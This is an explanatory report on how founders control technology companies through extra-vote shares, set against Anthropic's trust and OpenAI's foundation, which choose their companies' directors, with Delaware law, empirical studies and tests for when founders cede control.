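# Founder Control at Technology Companies and at AI Labs That Gave Up the Choice of Directors

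## Who controls a company, and how

Founder control is the power of the people who started a company to decide who runs it, often long after other investors have come to own most of it. At large American technology companies, founders usually hold this power through shares with extra votes. Two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), Anthropic and OpenAI, work differently. A trust at Anthropic and a nonprofit foundation at OpenAI choose most or all of the directors, the small group responsible for a company's management.

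Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998, and since 2015 it has belonged to a parent company, Alphabet. Page and Brin control Alphabet through shares that carry more votes each than the ones the public usually buys. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, in the same way. He started Facebook with some fellow students at Harvard in 2004 and is still Meta's chief executive.

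According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), a group of researchers who left OpenAI because they worried it would not develop AI safely started Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021, and the company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, while its seven founders hold just over half of the votes on most other matters. Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and does not plan to sell shares to the public until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News's *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI's operating business.

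Founders who can keep control of their companies rarely give it to anyone else. Because this is rare, giving up control may be evidence that a founder wanted somebody to be able to overrule them, but that depends on which powers the founder gave up. "Control" can mean any of several powers that company law treats separately.

### Shareholders, directors and the chief executive

A shareholder owns part of a company but has no right to run it. *Directors and Officers*, the part of the Delaware Code that covers boards, gives the management of every corporation to its board of directors unless the law or the company's founding document provides otherwise. Anthropic and many other large American companies are Delaware corporations. Every state has an equivalent rule, according to Open Casebook, an online collection of legal teaching texts.

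Shareholders elect the directors, normally at an annual meeting, and the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote can ordinarily remove a director with or without cause. The board makes the major business decisions, and it appoints and dismisses the chief executive and other officers under the procedures in the bylaws (the company's internal rules). A few major decisions also need the shareholders' consent, as the State of Delaware explains in *The Delaware Way*, its official guide to the subject. A merger usually does, and so does a sale of substantially all the company's assets.

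Someone who holds every vote in a company therefore cannot, as a shareholder, dismiss the chief executive, and has to elect directors who will. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* applied the point to Anthropic, where the trust can elect and remove most of the directors, but the prospectus (the document that describes the company to investors) gives it no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

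*Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, describes directors as agents for the stockholders who must protect the interests of the corporation. They are therefore not simply delegates of whoever elected them. They owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act loyally and with care on someone else's behalf. A director who does what a founder wants, knowing that it harms the company, breaches these duties. But boards still have considerable discretion, because under the business judgment rule courts defer to decisions that directors made loyally and carefully. A person who can choose the directors therefore has influence mostly by selecting them, and afterwards because everyone knows that the same person can replace them.

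OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, saying that he had lost their confidence. He was back five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes the reversal to a pressure campaign by Microsoft (then OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, and adds that two of the directors who had fired him resigned. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the people who objected had leverage without a vote because the company needed their money and work.

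### Votes, seats and money

A company's charter, which Delaware law calls the certificate of incorporation, creates the company and sets the rights of its shares. Changing it generally requires board approval and a shareholder vote, so its terms are much harder to change than an ordinary company policy. The charter can divide the shares into classes.

A share class is a set of shares with the same rights. Some classes carry more votes per share than others, and some carry no votes or no claim on the company's profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes dual-class stock as a way for a company to raise money from public investors while leaving most of the votes with a few insiders, most often its founders. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology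 companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class. Across all industries the proportion was 41%, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

In a hypothetical company with 100 shares, the founder owns 10 and other investors own 90. The founder's economic stake, the percentage of the company's value that the founder owns, is 10%. If the company is worth $1 billion, that stake is worth $100 million.

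If every share carries one vote, the founder's voting power, the percentage of all votes that a holder can cast on a given matter, is also 10%. That may be enough for real influence, particularly if the other 90% of the shares belong to thousands of people who never act together. But the founder loses if the other shareholders all vote the other way.

Now suppose that the charter gives the founder's shares ten votes each and leaves everyone else with one. The founder has 100 votes, the other investors have 90, and the founder's voting power is 100 out of 190, or 52.6%. The economic stake is still 10%. In general, a founder who owns a fraction *s* of the shares, with *k* votes apiece against one for all others, has voting power of

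*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

and this exceeds one half whenever *s* is larger than 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes a share the threshold is one eleventh, or about 9.1%. The founder in the example is only just above it. If the company raised money by issuing ten more ordinary shares, the count would be 100 votes against 100, and the founder could no longer win alone.

A stake of 10% is realistic for founders of a very large company. Amodei and his six co-founders together own about that much of Anthropic, a holding worth nearly $150 billion at the public offering price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

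If the invented company has five directors, the founder's 52.6% of the votes is normally enough to elect all five, because each seat goes to whoever wins the vote for it. Some charters instead allow cumulative voting, which lets a minority win a seat by putting all its votes behind one candidate. The founder can also block a merger or a change to the charter. Lawyers call control entrenched when the other shareholders cannot outvote or remove those who hold it. The founder's control is entrenched because the other 90 shares together carry too few votes, even though their owners bear 90% of the cost of a mistake.

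Other shareholders can still bring proposals to the annual meeting, but a controlling founder does not have to accept them. At Meta, shareholder activists tried for years to use such proposals to raise policy issues about children's safety, and the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the same subject, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

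The choice of directors can be separated from voting power, though the two have gone together so far. Delaware law lets a charter give the holders of any class of shares the right to elect one or more directors by themselves, however few shares the class contains. The invented company could add a single special share that has no claim on its profits but lets its holder elect three of the five directors. The founder would still have a 10% economic stake and 52.6% of the voting power on general matters, but those votes would fill only two seats.

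Appointment power is the right to elect and remove directors. The holder of the special share now has this power over a majority of the board. Under the Delaware Code, when a class of shares elects its own directors, only the holders of that class can remove them without cause, so the founder cannot undo the appointments. If the founder is also the chief executive, the three directors can dismiss the founder from that job.

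A merger or charter amendment that needs shareholder approval still needs the founder's votes, so the founder and the board can each block it. The board alone hires and fires the chief executive. How much power the founder has really lost depends a good deal on who holds the special share, because an old friend may side with the founder more often than a stranger with firm views of her own would.

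The timing of elections can also limit the power to appoint directors. Delaware lets a company divide its board into as many as three groups, only one of which comes up for election each year. Unless the charter provides otherwise, shareholders can then remove a director only for cause, such as misconduct. Someone who buys a majority of the votes in a company with three equal groups wins a third of the seats at the first annual meeting and has to wait another year for the next third.

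### What directors must aim at

The rules for choosing directors are separate from the law on what directors may pursue in office. Anthropic's and OpenAI's businesses both use a special legal form that changes what their directors may pursue.

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit corporation (PBC) as a for-profit company intended to produce a public benefit and operate responsibly. Its charter must name the benefit. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

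The difference is clearest when a company is for sale. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation who sell control of it must generally seek the best price for the shareholders. On 29 July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's court for corporate disputes, held for the first time that directors of a PBC do not have this duty. The case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, challenged a financing deal that the board of MPower Financing had approved. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises companies, reads the decision as confirming that PBC directors must balance the other interests against the shareholders' financial interests.

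That "must" is hard to enforce. The statute gives people who stand to gain from the public benefit no claim against the directors. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's valuation, 2% would be about $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold is the one that matters, and many investors could meet it. They would then face a standard that favors the directors. A director's decision on the balance passes if it is informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. The Chancery judge applied this protection in *Drakes Landing*, but *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that the court also alluded to possible stricter review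 when a PBC sells control.

PBC status therefore allows directors to put something ahead of profit but puts only modest pressure on them to do so. It doesn't change who elects them. The founder with 52.6% of the votes would choose the entire board of a PBC, as at any other company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust, treated the two matters separately. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, they describe the PBC form as the company's first step and the trust, added on top of it, as the main innovation.

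### Controlled companies

In a notice on its listing rules, Nasdaq (2009) defined a "controlled company" as one in which an individual, a group or another company holds more than 50% of the voting power for the election of directors. The invented founder's company meets this definition if the founder's shares carry ten votes each, but not if they carry one.

Listed companies must normally have a majority of independent directors, meaning roughly people without ties to the company that could sway their judgment. Controlled companies are exempt from this requirement. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's handbook for public companies, they also don't need an independent compensation committee, which sets executives' pay, or an independent committee to nominate directors. Under Nasdaq's rule, any independent directors they have must still meet separately.

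Anthropic is a controlled company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* attributes this status to the trust's power over the board rather than to the founders' 50.1% of the general vote. On that reading, a company can qualify without its founders choosing most of the directors, so the label alone is no evidence that they do. The founders may still benefit from the status. Anthropic has used the exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei, its president, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles nominations.

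## How founders keep control through extra votes

### Google

Google listed on the Nasdaq in August 2004 with two classes of stock. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while the founders and many other existing shareholders kept Class B shares, which carry ten. Both classes had the same claim on the company's profits. Page, writing for himself and Brin in Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, warned that new shareholders would share fully in the company's economic future but would have little say in its strategy.

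Page mainly wanted the freedom to fund long-term projects, such as one with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars. He thought that pressure from the stock market pushes companies to give up such opportunities to meet quarterly forecasts. He also wanted to make Google hard to take over. He compared Google mostly with newspaper publishers, such as The New York Times Company and Dow Jones, whose owners had used dual-class shares to protect serious news coverage from swings in profit. In his view, Google had a similar responsibility because people relied on it for unbiased information, and the extra votes would help it meet that responsibility. Page was therefore using a duty to the public as a reason for founders to keep control. Anthropic's trust also rests on a public purpose, but that purpose is a reason for someone other than the founders to choose most of the directors.

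Page conceded that some investors would expect the founders to use their votes to benefit themselves, and that academic studies had conflicting findings on whether dual-class shares lower a company's share price.

After the listing, the two founders and Eric Schmidt, then the chief executive, had 37.6% of the voting power between them, and all the executives and directors together had 61.4%. Page expected the founders' percentage to rise as shares changed hands, because a Class B share turns into a Class A share when its owner sells it. For example, if a company has 100 ten-vote shares, of which the founders own 40 and early investors own 60, the founders have 40% of the votes. If the investors then sell all their shares to the public, those shares carry 60 votes instead of 600, and the founders have 400 votes out of 460, or 87%.

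By 2012 Page, Brin and Schmidt held a majority of the votes and worried about losing it. Google paid its staff partly in new shares and sometimes used them to buy companies, and every new voting share diluted the founders' control. In Google's *2011 Founders' Letter*, published in April 2012, Page and Brin proposed a third class of shares, Class C, with no votes. Shareholders would receive one Class C share for every share they already owned, so the distribution wouldn't change anyone's voting power. Google could then use Class C shares to pay employees and buy companies without diluting anyone's votes.

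A committee of independent directors considered the plan for 15 months before the board approved it. The plan also needed a majority of the shareholders' votes, and Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, wrote that he expected it to pass because Page, Brin and Schmidt controlled a majority and supported it. This is a very clear case of entrenchment, because the founders' own votes were enough to approve a change meant to preserve their voting power.

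The three men accepted one limit, which Google called "stapling". They signed an agreement under which any of them who sold a Class C share also had to sell a Class B share or convert it to a one-vote share. Without it, they could have sold all their Class C shares, halved their economic stake and kept every vote. The agreement prevented their own sales from widening the gap between their votes and their economic stake, at least until their holdings fell below set thresholds.

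Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) puts Page's voting power at 27.4% and Brin's at 25.3%, as of 6 April 2026. Together they have a majority of 52.7%. Founders can control a company for years without running it. Page and Brin are both directors and employees on a salary of $1 a year, while the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a founder.

Brin and Page's economic stakes are much smaller than their voting power. Brin has about 359 million Class B shares and, according to Alphabet's *SEC Form 4* (2026), about 360 million Class C shares. Alphabet has roughly 12.1 billion shares, including the 5,438 million Class C shares reported in its *Form 10-K* (2026), so Brin owns about 5.9% of the company. If Page also has about as many Class C shares as Class B shares, as stapling would tend to produce, he owns about 6.4%. Together they would then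 own a little over 12% of the company, while holding 52.7% of the votes.

Non-voting shares also bring the stake that a founder with ten-vote shares needs below one eleventh. If a fraction *n* of all shares has no vote, then supervoting shares with *k* votes each carry a majority once they exceed

(1 − *n*) / (*k* + 1)

of the company. At Alphabet *n* is about 45%, so the threshold is about 5.0%. Page's and Brin's Class B shares come to 6.2%. As *n* approaches one, the threshold approaches zero, and a founder could in principle control a company while owning almost none of it. Anthropic's Class F share, which has 50.1% of the general vote and no economic rights, gets to the same place in one step.

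### Meta and Snap

Facebook listed in 2012 with the same ratio of ten votes to one. Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, now has 99.8% of the ten-vote shares and 60.8% of the total voting power, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). His economic stake is about 13.5%, calculated from the share counts in Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026). If every Meta share carried one vote, the other shareholders could easily outvote him, although he would still be the largest single holder by a wide margin. BlackRock, the biggest outside holder in the proxy statement, has 2.8% of the votes.

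Unlike Page or Brin, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes by himself. He would keep it until his supervoting shares fell below one eleventh of the company's shares, so he could sell about a third of them and still win every vote alone.

In 2016 Facebook proposed issuing non-voting shares, which would have let Zuckerberg give away most of his fortune without losing control. Shareholders sued, and the company withdrew the plan in September 2017, shortly before the trial.

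Snap, the owner of Snapchat, went further when it listed in March 2017. The public could buy only shares with no votes. Earlier investors kept shares with one vote each, and the two founders, Evan Spiegel and Bobby Murphy, kept ten-vote shares that gave them just under 89% of the voting power. Snap can issue more public shares without reducing the founders' voting power. Some large investors objected, and a few months later S&P Dow Jones Indices, which decides what goes into the S&P 500, responded by closing that index to new companies with more than one share class. It dropped the rule in 2023.

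### How common extra votes are

Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counted the operating companies that have listed in the United States each year since 1980, and his totals bear out the figures that Lichtenberg took from him. Adding up the yearly counts gives this series:

| Years | Technology listings with more than one class | Other listings with more than one class |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1999 | 99 of 2,193 (4.5%) | 327 of 3,946 (8.3%) |
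| 2000–2009 | 42 of 573 (7.3%) | 80 of 726 (11.0%) |
| 2010–2014 | 21 of 207 (10.1%) | 67 of 422 (15.9%) |
| 2015–2019 | 59 of 165 (35.8%) | 55 of 381 (14.4%) |
| 2020–2025 | 103 of 227 (45.4%) | 108 of 503 (21.5%) |

Technology companies used to be less likely than others to have more than one class of shares, and the big change came in 2015. In 2004, only three of the 61 that went public had more than one class. In 2011 and 2012 together, 11 of 76 did, although Page and Brin wrote in 2012 that such structures had become "somewhat standard" among newer technology companies.

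About half of technology companies still list without extra votes for anyone. In 2025, 16 of 31 did, and in Ritter's table companies with more than one share class have never outnumbered the rest. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) describes most technology listings from 2020 to 2025 as dual-class, but its sample is narrower and leaves out some companies with unusual legal structures. Even in that sample, the dual-class proportion for 2013 to 2025 as a whole is below 40%.

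Dual-class shares are much more common among the largest technology listings, however. When Adams and Ferreira weighted each listing by the company's market value, dual-class companies made up close to 95% of technology listings in 2020 through 2022 and again in 2025. SpaceX continued the pattern when it listed in June 2026 with ten-vote shares for Elon Musk and a few other insiders. Comparing Anthropic with all technology companies that go public therefore gives a very different answer from comparing it with the largest ones, where it is unusual for a founder to list with a single class of shares.

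These counts don't measure founder control, either. Some companies with more than one class of shares belong to a parent company. When Intel listed its subsidiary Mobileye in 2022, it kept all the ten-vote shares and about 99% of the votes. Adams and Ferreira found that a founder was chief executive at 47% of dual-class companies when they listed, compared with 38% of single-class ones. Because more companies list with a single class, most founder-led companies in their data went public with one vote per share, as Amazon did in 1997.

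### The argument for founder control, and the argument against

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2016) is the best-known modern defense of founder control. The two law professors use "idiosyncratic vision" to mean a founder's belief about how to make a company more valuable that outsiders don't share and the founder can't prove to them in advance. Investors who lose patience may stop the project and replace the founder before anybody finds out whether the idea was good. Control lets the founder decide how long to persist. If the idea works, outside shareholders profit in proportion to their shares. On this account, that gives them a reason to accept fewer votes and the risk that the founder will abuse control, since they could not have got those gains from a founder they were able to interrupt.

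Google's founders made a similar argument in 2012. The first phone running Android, Google's operating system, took more than three years to ship, and the system took another three to catch on. But the founders were defending their own control, and their example is a success. Meta's Reality Labs, which makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, is a better test because nobody knows yet how it will turn out. Meta attributed 18% of its 2025 costs, or about $21 billion, to Reality Labs. To Goshen and Hamdani, this might be the sort of project that needs protection from impatient shareholders, but it might also be a very expensive mistake that shareholders would have stopped. Outsiders can't tell which, at least while the spending is going on, and Adams and Ferreira point out that founders get the same protection whether they are right or wrong.

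Bebchuk and Kastiel, persistent critics of dual-class shares, accept in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that founder control may be a good idea when a company lists, but they object to its lasting forever. A founder who at 30 understood a market better than anyone may no longer do so at 60, and heirs who never understood it may inherit the votes. Shareholders also cannot rely on a founder to give up control once it has become harmful, because the founder would get only part of the resulting rise in the company's value but would lose all the personal advantages of being in charge.

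One reply is that nobody forces investors to buy. They can read the charter before a company lists and pay less for shares with fewer votes, so that the founder bears the expected cost. Defenders of dual-class shares can add that a fixed end date would bring back the pressure these shares were meant to remove, because the founder would worry about the share price as the date approached. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose getting around this by letting the other shareholders vote to extend the founder's control when the period ends. A founder with a good record would probably win that vote, but one whose long-term plan is unpopular might lose even if the plan is right. Goshen and Hamdani most want to protect this second kind of founder.

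Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019) added a second objection, about the size of the founder's stake, in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*. Suppose that a founder owns a fraction *α* of a company and can do something that is worth *B* to the founder personally but lowers the company's total value by *L*. It might be hiring a friend or buying a fashionable business that isn't worth the price. The founder bears only *αL* of the loss, and so gains overall whenever

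*L* < *B* / *α*

A founder who owns the entire company would never destroy more than a dollar of its value for a dollar of personal benefit. At Zuckerberg's 13.5% stake, the limit is about $7.40, and at Brin's 5.9% it is about $17. The limit rises faster and faster as the stake shrinks, and Class C shares and similar devices let founders keep control with very small stakes. Courts and fiduciary duties rule out the crudest ways for a founder to profit at the company's expense, but they do little about a founder who likes running a bigger company.

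Defenders can answer that percentages are misleading at this scale. Zuckerberg has about 342 million shares, so each $10 fall in Meta's share price costs him about $3.4 billion, and few personal benefits are worth that much. I expect this to be a good answer when the benefit is money, such as an inflated salary. It is weaker when the founder wants something that money can't buy, such as influence over how billions of people communicate.

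Adams and Ferreira review theoretical work that answers part of the objection by showing how supervoting shares can make it easier for a founder to hand control to a better manager. A founder with ordinary shares has to sell a large block of the company to hand over control, and the two sides must agree on its price. The founder knows more about the company than the buyer does and can hold out for too much. If the founder overstates the company's value by $20 billion, that adds $10 billion to the price of a 50% block, but less than $2 billion to the price of a 9.1% block of supervoting shares. With less money in dispute, a sale is more likely. However, this result depends on the founder getting no private benefits from control, while Bebchuk and Kastiel's objections depend on those benefits being large. Much of the theoretical dispute is therefore about how much founders enjoy being in charge,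 which is hard to measure.

### What the evidence shows

Ritter found that the 309 dual-class technology companies that listed between 1980 and 2024 returned an average of 18.6 percentage points more than established companies of similar size and with a similar ratio of book value to market value. The 3,025 single-class technology companies trailed their matches by 2.4 points. Outside technology, the two groups performed similarly, with dual-class companies trailing by 12.1 points and single-class companies by 13.8. He measured returns for investors who bought at the end of the first day of trading and held for three years, or until the company left the stock market.

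The technology result doesn't show that extra votes cause better performance. Founders with the most promising companies may be the ones who can insist on extra votes. Also, about 20% of the single-class technology companies went public in 1999 and 2000, just before technology shares collapsed, compared with 13% of the dual-class ones. And three years is too short to test Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument, which is about what happens much later.

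In *Extreme Governance*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) looked at company value instead of returns. They compiled a list of American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. Insiders at these companies had on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the economic rights. Because the two percentages differ, the researchers could estimate the effect of each separately. Companies were worth more, relative to their assets, when insiders had a larger economic stake, and less when insiders had more votes, as the small-stake objection predicts.

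A company's choice of share structure may depend on its prospects, so the researchers also tried to isolate the part of that choice unrelated to them. One of their predictors was whether the company was named after its founder, because they expected such founders to be especially reluctant to lose control. These estimates were in the same direction as the earlier ones but less statistically certain. When Adams and Ferreira reviewed earlier studies of this kind in 2008, they thought few dealt convincingly with the fact that companies choose their own share structures, and they still describe the evidence on company value as inconclusive.

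Company age may explain some of the disagreement. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste compared American dual-class companies with similar single-class companies from the time they listed, using data from 1980 to 2015. The dual-class companies started out with higher valuations, but this advantage faded over time, while the gap between the controlling shareholders' votes and their economic stake tended to widen. A study of young companies could therefore link dual-class shares to higher valuations even if a study of older companies linked them to lower ones. The pattern fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's view that founder control gets worse with age. It could also arise if founders tend to list with extra votes when investors are unusually excited about their companies, and the excitement then wears off.

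Adams and Ferreira tested entrenchment more directly by measuring how long chief executives last. Founders who were chief executive at the listing and whose replacement appears in the data were replaced after an average of 5.16 years at dual-class companies and 5.39 years at single-class ones. If dual-class shares kept founders in their jobs regardless of performance, one would expect founders to last longer at dual-class companies. But many dual-class listings are recent, and a founder who listed a company in 2021 has not had time to stay for ten years. Among companies still in the data seven years after listing, 75% of founders at dual-class companies were still chief executive, compared with 67% at single-class companies. The difference is small, and the comparison excludes companies that failed or were acquired. Tenure is also an incomplete measure of control, since founders can give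 up the chief executive's job but keep their votes, as Google's did.

Whether founders get extra votes seems to depend on their bargaining power. *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (Aggarwal, Eldar, Hochberg and Litov, 2022) attributes the growth of dual-class structures to founder-controlled companies. The gap between founders' votes and their economic stake was largest when they had the most bargaining power over investors. The paper traces the increase over time to plentiful private capital and to technology that made companies cheaper to build, both of which left founders less dependent on any particular investor. Adams and Ferreira's data fit this account. Between 2000 and 2012, 4.1% of venture-backed companies listed with more than one class of shares, compared with 38.8% of venture-backed technology companies between 2013 and 2025.

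Given the finding on bargaining power, a single-class listing by itself is weak evidence about what a founder wanted. Some founders without extra votes may have been happy to let shareholders overrule them, but others probably asked for more votes and didn't get them, or never had the leverage to ask. Evidence that a founder could have kept control and chose not to would be much stronger.

### Sunset clauses

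A sunset clause is a charter term that ends special voting rights after a set time or event. The simplest kind converts every supervoting share to an ordinary one on a set date, such as seven or ten years after the listing. Other clauses take effect when the founder dies or leaves the company, or when their holding falls below a certain size. The rule that converts a Class B share when its owner sells it is weaker than these, because a founder who never sells can keep the votes indefinitely.

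Twilio, a communications software company, is an example of what can happen when extra votes expire. It listed in 2016 with ten-vote shares that were set to lose their extra votes after seven years, and they did so in June 2023. Activist investors, who buy shares to press for changes, were soon campaigning against management. Jeff Lawson, a co-founder, stepped down as chief executive in January 2024. A critic of dual-class shares would say the expiry made management accountable to shareholders as planned, while Goshen and Hamdani might say investors interrupted a founder too early.

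Sunset clauses are fairly common but far from universal. In a 2018 speech, *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said that nearly half of the companies that had listed with dual-class shares over the previous 15 years had given insiders extra votes forever. Aggarwal and his colleagues found that founders with more bargaining power are less likely to have agreed to a sunset clause.

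Adding a sunset clause later is difficult because the people who would lose votes can usually block it. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* sets out a shareholder proposal that asked Meta's board to move to one vote per share, preferably within seven years. PRI is an international network of investors that promotes responsible investment. In 2026, Meta's board again opposed a proposal on its dual-class structure, arguing that the structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term and that independent directors protect the other shareholders. It also opposed a proposal to publish voting results separately for each class, which would have shown how the holders of one-vote shares had voted. Even if all of those holders had voted against Zuckerberg on either proposal, they would have had less than 40% of the votes.

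## What counts as giving up control

A founder can end up without control of a company in several ways. Some founders never take extra votes. Others sell so many shares to raise money that they lose their majority. Investors outvote some founders or replace them as chief executive. A very small number of founders hand the power to choose directors to a disinterested body, whose members have no financial stake in the company.

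In this report, founders cede control only if they give the power to appoint a majority of directors to a disinterested body that they do not command, even though they could have kept that power. Writers on start-ups often use the phrase more loosely. Broughman and Fried (2018), in *Do Founders Control Start-Up Firms that Go Public?*, write that founders typically have to cede control to get money from venture capital firms, which buy shares in young private companies. Those founders are exchanging control for investment, an ordinary business deal that does not count as ceding control here.

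### One vote per share

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all went public with a single class of ordinary shares, and a founder led each for more than 20 years. Jeff Bezos was Amazon's chief executive from 1994 to 2021, Bill Gates led Microsoft from 1975 to 2000, and Jensen Huang has led Nvidia since 1993.

Bezos and Gates owned large blocks of ordinary shares when their companies listed, so an opponent would have needed the great majority of the other votes to beat them. Huang owns only a few percent of Nvidia. For many years the other shareholders have had enough votes to replace the directors, who could then replace Huang. Presumably they haven't wanted to, given how well Nvidia has done. Broughman and Fried describe this kind of control as conditional, because a chief executive can do mostly what he likes only while the directors and shareholders are satisfied.

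None of these three founders gave control to anyone. They had one vote per share, like the founders of about half of the technology companies that list in the United States. In Broughman and Fried's random sample of 652 venture-backed companies that went public between 1990 and 2012, only 34 had more than one class of shares. A founder who willingly answers to other shareholders still has not handed control to a disinterested body, because those shareholders mostly want a return on their money.

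### Selling shares to raise money

A founder can lose a majority of the votes without selling any shares, because every new voting share the company issues dilutes the founder's votes. The companies in Broughman and Fried's sample raised an average of about $94 million over five rounds of venture capital before they listed. The founders of the average company together held 11.1% of the votes at listing and 6.3% three years later. The true averages are probably a little higher, because the filings can leave out former executives who own less than 5%.

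Founders of the most valuable companies kept more votes, but usually not enough for control. In the sample, 27 companies were worth over $1.5 billion when they listed, and their founders had 19% of the votes on average. Only four of the 27 had a founder as chief executive who held at least 30% of the votes, even counting those of any co-founders. Google's founders instead gained voting power, as Page had expected, and had about 57% of the votes by April 2006.

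When a company sells shares, it gets money and the buyers get votes. The founder's wish to build a bigger company is enough to explain the sale, without supposing that the founder also wanted somebody to be able to overrule them.

### Losing control to investors

Venture capital firms usually negotiate for board seats as well as shares. Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, followed the boards of 7,780 American start-ups that raised venture capital between 2002 and 2017. They combined a commercial database with the forms companies file when they sell shares privately, and sorted directors into executives, investors and independents. In their scheme, entrepreneurs control a board if executives hold more than half the seats, or exactly half when investors hold fewer, and the same rule applies to investors. On all other boards the two sides share control,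 and independent directors can usually break a tie.

At the first round of financing, entrepreneurs controlled 48% of boards and investors controlled 20%. By the second round, the median board had two executives, two investors and one independent director. By the fourth, investors controlled 62% of boards. Dilution explains only part of the shift, which remained after Ewens and Malenko accounted for the entrepreneurs' ownership stakes. The figures may overstate founders' power, because every executive on the board counts as an entrepreneur, including a chief executive whom investors hired to replace a founder.

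Founders have been getting better terms, however. Among start-ups that first raised venture capital in 2003, investors controlled 60% of boards after the second round, compared with about 25% among those that first raised it in 2013. Ewens and Malenko link this change to founders' growing bargaining power, which Aggarwal and his colleagues also linked to the spread of extra votes. After Amazon began selling cloud computing in 2006, for example, many internet companies no longer needed to buy expensive hardware before they had any customers. In the industries that benefited most from cloud computing, investors' control of early boards fell relative to other industries. A founder who first raised venture capital in 2013 was therefore much more likely to have control to give up than one who did so in 2003.

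An independent director with the deciding vote is the nearest thing to a neutral body in an ordinary start-up. Ewens and Malenko think that founders and investors agree to have one so that neither side can exploit the other. As evidence, they found that such a director was 19% more likely at the first round if an investor had a record of replacing chief executives. But she has only one of five seats and doesn't choose the other directors. The founder usually accepts her as part of a funding deal, and gets some protection against the investors in return.

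Founders care who controls the board partly because the board can dismiss them. *The Founder's Dilemma* (Wasserman, 2011) analyzed 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. When the companies were three years old, half of the founders were no longer chief executive. In the fourth year only 40% still had the job, and fewer than 25% led their companies' public offerings. *The transition from founder to CEO* (van Dijk, 2018), a summary of Wasserman's work, puts the proportion forced to step down at four in five.

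Broughman and Fried found a higher share of founders still in charge when their companies listed, 41.2%, and the earlier studies they cite found between 51% and 60%. Three years after the listing, only 21.2% of the companies in their sample were still public with a founder as chief executive. Not every founder who left the job was dismissed, since some may have wanted to leave, and others lost it because their company was bought or failed.

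Success does not seem to protect founders much. In *When Founders are Replaced*, Wasserman (2012) told an audience at Stanford, "Your success will breed your demise." Broughman and Fried ranked companies by how much money their venture capital firms had made, and found that a founder was chief executive at about 40% of listings in every tenth of the ranking.

One theory is that founders accept investors' control because they hope to regain it later. Venture capital firms give up their special rights when a company goes public, and they usually begin selling their shares within months. In 1998 the law professors Bernard Black and Ronald Gilson argued that this gives a founder something like an option to regain control if the company succeeds. Broughman and Fried doubt that the option is worth much. They estimate that about 3% of the start-ups that first raised venture capital between 1990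 and 2002 went public and still had a founder as chief executive three years later. That founder and any co-founders together also held at least 30% of the votes in only 0.4% of the start-ups. Founders may overrate their chances, though. If Black and Gilson are right about what founders want, those who let investors take over the board are hoping to control the company later, which is almost the opposite of wanting someone else to control it.

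In *The throne vs. the kingdom*, Wasserman offers a simpler explanation, that founders have to give up control to get the resources they need from other people to build a valuable company. Among 6,130 American start-ups, he found that those whose founders still controlled the board or held the chief executive's job were significantly less valuable. This doesn't prove that keeping control lowers a company's value, because investors may put more money into the most promising start-ups and demand more power there.

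### Four tests

Founders have ceded control of a company only if:

1. they had control to give;
2. they do not command the body that received it;
3. that body chooses a majority of the directors; and
4. they cannot take the power back alone.

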